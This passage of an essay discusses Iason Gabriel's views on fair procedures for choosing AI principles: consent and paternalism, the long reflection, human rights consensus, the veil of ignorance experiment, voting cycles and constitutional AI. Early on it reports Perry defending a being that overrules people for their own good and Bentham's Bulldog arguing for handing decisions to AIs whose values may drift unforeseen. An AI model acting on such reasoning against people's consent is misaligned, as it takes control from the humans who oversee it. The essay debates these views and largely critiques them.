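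Gabriel answered that someone who consents, with enough information and without coercion, is very likely not being dominated. For him, the real question was what happens when a person refuses and the being replies that it is acting in their best interests. Perry said he was defending exactly that. Gabriel agreed that non-domination is probably good for people's welfare, but he thought its value also comes from autonomy, the capacity of free-thinking, conscious creatures to make their own decisions. In his view, even an "amazing paternalist" would need political legitimacy.

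If autonomy matters in itself, people can still object to being overruled even when human error has been removed. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters, but Perry's comparison with parents does not help such a person much either. Parents overrule children because children cannot yet decide for themselves, not merely because children know less. If knowing more were enough, any expert would be entitled to take charge of a layperson's life.

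Perry later described a harder case for Gabriel, a planet of wild animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another. A utilitarian civilisation that found it would act very differently from a democratic, pluralist one. Consent can't be used as a guide here, because the animals can neither give nor refuse it. Gabriel replied only that people already show some signs of agreeing on things such as relieving needless suffering.

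A more practical counterpart to Perry's view appears in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), where the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once these are aligned, coherent and well tested. The AIs should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. People could consent to the handover, since they would build these wiser beings themselves. It is less clear that they would have consented to what came later, because the AIs might reason their way to values nobody had foreseen.

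### The long reflection

Perry asked how Gabriel's view fitted with the long reflection, an idea he credited to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Under this proposal, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long period on moral inquiry before settling its long-term future. Gabriel's paper also mentions the idea and cites a 2018 episode of Perry's Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*.

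In that episode, MacAskill suggested that the period might last a million years, which he considered short beside the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out. A mistake about how to use that time could do enormous harm. He said that maximising pleasure and maximising satisfied preferences require much the same actions today, but might require very different universes once technology removed the constraints. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans kept the final judgement or gave it up only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to simply tell very capable AIs to "Figure out what's right and then do that". Like Gabriel, MacAskill opposed building in a moral theory straight away, but his reason was to keep humanity's options open. He thought it very unlikely that events would follow this plan.

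In Perry's account, people would use the long reflection to decide whether a true moral theory exists, and then what to do with all the resources humanity could reach. They might choose a pluralist arrangement in which somebody could reserve part of the universe for monuments that calculate mathematics ever more precisely. If they decided that only conscious experience matters, they might instead fill the universe with blissful minds. They would have to ask whether it matters that a mind is in touch with reality. They might even conclude that rights and autonomy had never mattered in themselves and were only useful to creatures who knew too little.

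Gabriel worried that putting safety first could mean overlooking people who now die of neglected diseases or lack a subsistence income. Perry replied that moral uncertainty does not extend to basic needs, so nobody would put off relieving poverty until the long reflection. Gabriel accepted this and apologised in case he had misunderstood. MacAskill had included poverty among the problems that humanity might fix along the way. But it remains unclear whether safety or poverty relief should come first when money and attention are limited. Perry appealed to the astronomical number of possible future lives, which seems to favour safety.

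Gabriel also thought a pause in technological development was probably not feasible. Perry agreed that it was unclear whether anyone could stop for a "thousand year philosophy convention".

Perry found it harder to deal with the people who would remain unpersuaded. Gabriel said that if the philosophers emerged after a thousand years with a theory, and others who were just as reasonable and well informed told them they were wrong, the philosophers would be back where they started. They might have grown more confident, but they would have no more right to impose their view than anyone had before. They would have to argue for it through a political process, and if they lost, humanity might have to give up some options. He thought that a long reflection in the other sense, a worldwide conversation about values, would be just as valuable now. A stable consensus reached without coercion might even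 be moral progress. He preferred to go "a small step at a time, possibly in perpetuity", under continuous democratic control.

Perry objected that Gabriel was assuming a lot about what minds far greater than ours could come to know. That is a fair criticism of step 1, the claim that nobody could be sure, but it does not affect the point about dissenters, which would hold even if the philosophers did know.

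### Could one argument persuade everyone?

Near the end of the interview, Perry suggested that coercion might never be necessary, because good enough reasons and evidence could convince basically any mind. Gabriel called this the perfect statement of a certain Enlightenment view of philosophy, and said that his whole project assumes it is probably false. He argued that if some arguments could convince basically anyone by reason alone, people would be able to identify them, and that in practice moral progress has taken much more than giving reasons. He added that if he was mistaken and such a "master argument" existed, its supporters could use it to win through the political process.

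The last point is strong because it means that believers in a master argument lose little except time by Gabriel's approach. His evidence that no such argument exists is weaker, since we can infer little from human philosophers' failure to find one about what far more capable reasoners could find. Universal agreement would also confer legitimacy only if people reached it through reasons. Perry pointed out that brain implants and similar technologies will give people more power to change one another from outside, and that it will become harder to say what counts as coercion. Gabriel agreed and said the same difficulty arises for autonomy.

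### How the debate has moved since

MacAskill has since come closer to Gabriel on whether people would agree. In 2018 he hoped that extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct morality, if there is one. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, the research institute where he now works, he and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting such convergence even under reasonably good conditions. People who agree today about health and wealth are mostly agreeing about things that serve almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more exactly, because even small differences between those goals would then lead to large disagreements.

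They argue this separately for moral realism and anti-realism. If moral realism is true, the correct theory will probably strike most people as very weird. People might accept it and still not act on it, or might avoid learning it in case it led them to act against their interests. If anti-realism is true, people have no single correct theory to converge on. Each person has to settle many details, such as which experiences are best and how far reflection may take them from where they started, and there is little reason to expect them to reach the same answers.

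This supports Gabriel's second step with arguments he did not give, and it applies even to people with superintelligent advisers. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a stricter test than MacAskill did in 2018, since they ask whether most people with power would come to act on the correct view, not just believe it.

They put more hope in bargaining. A majority with common-sense values might turn the Milky Way into its ideal society and leave the other reachable galaxies to a utilitarian minority, giving both groups nearly everything they wanted. They favour compromise because they think it is the most likely way to reach a very good future, whereas Gabriel would require it even if imposing the true morality led to a better future.

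In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill also gives the long reflection a smaller role. He now recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. In a note he adds that superintelligence might make reflection quick, so we shouldn't assume that the period must be long. In another note he makes room for legitimacy by counting a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so people who object to a benevolent dictator's seizure of power can deny that the resulting future is near-best. But he also criticises solving urgent problems one by one, because this offers no way to rank many huge problems that arrive together. Gabriel's small steps are open to the same criticism.

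Bentham's Bulldog concedes in *For A Deep Reflection* that a thousand-year freeze is untenable, and reports that Ord never meant the proposal that precisely. With AI, people might make more progress in a few years of reflection than unaided humans could in a thousand. This partly answers Gabriel's worry about feasibility, but it doesn't address the problem of dissenters, who may be no more willing to accept a theory that AIs reached in five years than one that philosophers reached in a thousand.

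MacAskill also wants societies to organise deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Replying to MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thought that solving this would take at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, so convincing that everyone accepted it. Such a breakthrough would in effect be Perry's master argument, but about how to reason rather than what is good. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) adds that humans cannot safely build or oversee powerful AIs, or serve as the target for aligning them, and that a lack of time to think is not their main problem. If he is right, Gabriel's alternative is also in trouble, because it relies on the same humans to reach fair principles by deliberating.

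## Three ways to choose principles fairly

Political theorists have long asked how people who disagree about morality can live under one state, and Gabriel adapts three of their answers to AI. People can look for principles they already share, ask what they would choose if they did not know their own position, or decide democratically. With each method, people can keep their own religion or philosophy and need only agree on principles for AI. Gabriel told Perry that each could help meet the condition of non-domination.

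### Overlapping consensus and human rights

An overlapping consensus is agreement on principles by people who hold them for different reasons. To find one, somebody has to survey the moral beliefs people already have and pick out the principles everyone supports. Designers could then build these into AI without imposing anyone's values on others.

Gabriel first considers choosing principles one society at a time. Critics in the United States, for example, have objected that parole algorithms depart from ideas of fairness basic to the country's own justice system. But a society may support oppressive practices, and societies with decent but different moral beliefs can still come into conflict. AI may also be hard to divide along national borders. The internet has kept many of the same design principles and protocols everywhere, despite governments' efforts to localise it. Gabriel therefore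 looks for a global consensus, and his main candidate is the doctrine of human rights.

On this view, most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence wherever they live, and perhaps that they are entitled to food, shelter, health care and education. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have proved useful in preventing harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel also derives rights from needs. He combines the fact that people are fragile and need certain goods with the value claim that they have moral standing, and concludes that they have a right to those goods. The argument respects the is-ought distinction because one of its premises is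 moral.

Positive rights are more useful for guiding an AI system than negative rights, but Gabriel says they have much less support in practice. Negative rights forbid people to do certain things to a person, while positive rights entitle the person to certain goods. If an AI system allocates hospital beds, negative rights forbid it to injure patients but do not give it a goal, whereas a positive right to health care does.

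Human rights have also historically been guarantees that states owe their citizens, so it is unclear what they require of software. The right to a fair trial, for example, gives almost no guidance on how a tutoring program should behave. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks human rights exist to protect people against "standard threats", which can change over time. If AI creates new threats, people may be owed protections that they have never claimed against a state. This makes human rights easier to extend to AI, but people would have to agree on each new right, and agreement on existing rights does not guarantee that they will.

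Consensus might also be found in the many ethics codes that organisations have written for AI. Gabriel discusses a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 such documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what these principles mean, whom they bind and how to implement them. One person may think fairness only rules out biased procedures, while another thinks it also covers who gains and who loses from the technology. People in an overlapping consensus can have different reasons for accepting a principle, but they need to agree on what it means, and these two people would build different systems.

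Companies and industry had written the largest share of the codes in the survey, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel told Perry that any claim to a meaningful global consensus on AI principles was premature, and that people could easily mistake a Western, affluent view of ethics for one. In the paper he asks for more than agreement on a list. The principles must come from a genuinely intercultural process, give concrete guidance, and keep their support once people have seen the principles in practice.

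Even a consensus that met this standard could be mistaken, and Gabriel wants any procedure to be able to handle that. When Perry asks whether international bodies are too idealistic a hope, Gabriel also worries that real-world politics would make their aims too modest. This is partly why he turns to a hypothetical choice.

### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position or beliefs, such as whether they are rich or poor, Christian or utilitarian. This prevents them from tilting the principles in their own favour. Rawls hoped people would still endorse their choice once they learned who they were.

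Gabriel points out that the choosers would need to know what kind of AI they were regulating, because they might want different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that helps to run schools or hospitals. He still expects some principles to recur. People would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He thinks, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under the strongest version of this principle, AI would count as aligned only if it brought the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

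That last prediction is controversial. Suppose four people have 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of some good, and an AI system can either add 10 to the smallest share or add 20 to the largest. The results are

- 20, 20, 30, 40, with a minimum of 20 and an average of 27.5, or
- 10, 20, 30, 60, with a minimum of 10 and an average of 30.

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would choose the first, to make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the second, to maximise the overall return.

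Gabriel later helped to put a similar choice to real people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) extended earlier veil experiments about the distribution of wealth to AI. The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had more trees than others, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

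The participant chose a principle for the assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richer fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. People in the control group knew which field they had when they chose, while people behind the veil learned this only afterward.

In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. The odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, which was small and gave a very uncertain estimate. In the two largest studies, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance to about 72%. One of the larger studies replaced the written description of the harvest with a game that people played in real time. When Weidinger and colleagues told participants that the others were bots, the odds were still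 4.5 times as high behind the veil. The effect was not significant when they replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the outcomes.

Afterwards the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now do better under the other principle, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest but now had a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group did. This supports Rawls's hope that people would still endorse their principles after the veil is lifted, although the extra round was hypothetical and nobody lost money by being consistent.

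Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the results better than fear of ending up with a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for even less. But the comparison is uneven, because the measure of fairness came from people's after-the-fact explanations of the choice it was meant to predict, while the measure of risk came from a general questionnaire.

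The experiment also left out much of what Gabriel wanted the veil to do. Participants didn't know which field was theirs, but they did know their own moral and religious beliefs, so the experiment tested whether they would give up an advantage rather than whether a Kantian and a utilitarian would agree. It offered only two principles, although some earlier experiments had found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. All participants in the first four studies lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers call for tests with more principles, more cultures and more realistic uses of AI, and they accept that experiments cannot settle which procedure is right.

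Perry asked whether a company that reasoned behind the veil would reach the same principles as a working international body. Gabriel answered "Possibly", and thought the veil might even yield more than a real parliament would. But the company would be imagining what everyone would accept without asking them, so its principles would still lack the legitimacy Gabriel wants for powerful systems.

### Voting and a constitution for AI

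In the paper, Gabriel discusses democracy under social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual views into collective decisions. In one approach, a system would collect people's ethical preferences in real time and combine them whenever it had to act. In the other, which is democratic, people would discuss principles and vote on them in advance. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he recommends only the democratic approach, which he describes as "democratic debate over a constitution for AI". In the paper he also uses "constitution" for the highest rules of a system, which set its fundamental goals and need stronger endorsement than the everyday rules beneath them.

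Adding up preferences runs into a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three voters must decide whether an AI system's top principle should be safety (A), the user's freedom (B) or help for the worst-off (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever principle the system adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. If the voters decide in two rounds, whoever chooses the order can decide the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A.

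Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can satisfy a few mild conditions at once, including that no single voter always gets their way.

Gabriel acknowledges that a democratic vote on principles can produce the same cycles. People would also have to decide how to vote, in what forum, and whether to represent individuals or states, and they might need another vote to settle each of these. He answers that no perfect system exists and that designing a good one is an art. Discussion can help, because people can compare the strengths of different proposals and build support for the best. It can even remove the cycle in some cases. If voters come to see the options as points on one scale, say from most to least cautious, and each prefers options closer to their own ideal,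 majority voting among an odd number of them cannot produce a cycle.

People may also fail to agree at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this often does little harm. When an AI system barely affects outsiders, people who cannot agree only miss the benefits of cooperating. They most need a common constitution when one group's system changes everyone's life.

### Whether current training methods confer legitimacy

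Developers already use methods that look democratic because many people contribute judgments to them. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that these methods give people who disagree with a system no good reason to accept its morally controversial decisions. For Schuster and Kilov, either an epistemic or a political reason would be enough. An epistemic reason is that the system is likely to be right, as when a patient defers to a surgeon. A political reason is that the decision came from a legitimate procedure, as when a voter accepts losing an election.

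Their main example is crowdsourcing, in which a system learns from many people's moral judgments. Its epistemic appeal rests on a more encouraging result of Condorcet's, the jury theorem. If each of three people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that a majority is right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

and it approaches certainty as the number of people grows. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to 35.2%, and more people make it worse. Schuster and Kilov accept that systems trained on crowds can outperform individuals at recognising blurred faces, because researchers can check the answers against known identities. In a moral controversy nobody has an independent answer to check against. If most contributors share a prejudice against old people, the system may simply learn it.

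They argue that the political case fails because the contributors neither deliberate nor vote for a policy. People who label hundreds of imaginary transplant cases do not know what rule a system will extract from them, whereas voters in a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place in the queue for an organ know what they are choosing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, has the same defect. It also tends to treat disagreement between people as noise, so the majority wins.

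Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, comes closest to what Gabriel describes. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements but split into two groups over others, such as whether AI should put the common good above individual rights. Schuster and Kilov accept that a vote like this, with proper deliberation, could make the written principles legitimate, but they object to the training that follows. Suppose the public chose the principles for a system that advises judges, and the trained system then recommended long sentences for minor drug offences, which nobody had voted for or could have predicted from the text.

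This objection would also count against much of ordinary government, since voters cannot foresee how officials and judges will apply a law. Schuster and Kilov base their proposal on that comparison. People generally accept the decisions of unelected public health officials because elected institutions oversee them indirectly and because the officials can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov would hold AI systems to both conditions, and add that the reasons given for a system's decision must be the ones that actually guided it. This would supplement Gabriel's procedures more than replace them, by giving people a say after a decision, when they can see what the principles have led to.

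Researchers are also trying to improve what goes into a constitution. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, note that a choice between two answers can have several explanations. In one example, a user writes a sentence of nonsense words and both answers ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer answer because the other seemed dismissive, not because it was more detailed. Their method therefore starts from people's written reasons and general statements of values. A language model rewrites these as principles, software groups similar ones, the model summarises each group, and a scoring step selects the final list. People preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for governing AI widely. The method can include far more people than a meeting could, but they still do not discuss anything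 with one another, and a model does much of the drafting.

### Agreed principles and particular cases

Even a fair procedure produces only a list of principles, which somebody must then apply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measured how much freedom this leaves to annotators. The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input to AI constitutions. For each pair of answers in their two datasets of human judgments, they asked the model GPT-4o which answer better fitted each principle. The principles could favour the same answer, different answers or neither.

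The principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs. When they agreed on an answer, annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the annotators were not breaking rules they had been given. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles required. The conflicts are stronger evidence against the idea that a list is enough, because even conscientious annotators would still have to choose between conflicting principles.

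The priorities changed again in the models. The researchers compared rankings by the share of pairs of principles that came out in opposite orders. In the first dataset, two reward models, which learn to predict people's choices and then guide training, differed from the human ranking on 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs. The language models trained with them differed on 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly more than before that training. So even if the public voted on the order of its principles, the finished system might not keep that order.

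*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses these measurements to argue that alignment always includes interpretation. A general principle doesn't settle which facts matter or how much weight it has against other principles, and adding more principles cannot settle these questions. When a request is unclear, a model may ask a question, refuse, or give a tentative answer, and each response applies its principles differently. A test that offers two fixed answers cannot show which of these the model would do. In a long conversation, an early interpretation can also limit later ones. Razeghi concludes that auditors need to examine the answers a model gives in use, and that the public would also learn from those answers what the model's constitution means.

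Gabriel's later work begins to address this problem. His account with Keeling already aimed at principles more sensitive to context, and he has since considered resource-rational contractualism, which also applies the idea of fair agreement to individual decisions. Its ideal is whatever rational people would agree to if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Since nobody can run that negotiation, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate its outcome, balancing accuracy against the time and computation available. They might apply a familiar rule to a routine case and reason more carefully about an unusual one.

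In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that a modified version centred on impartial deliberation could both identify principles and guide a system's moral reasoning efficiently. In 2020 Gabriel offered fair procedures mainly as a way for people to choose principles, but here the system would use a similar procedure when applying them. That would help with cases the principles do not settle, but it would also mean relying on a machine's estimate of what people would agree to, which is not the same as their consent even if the estimate is accurate.
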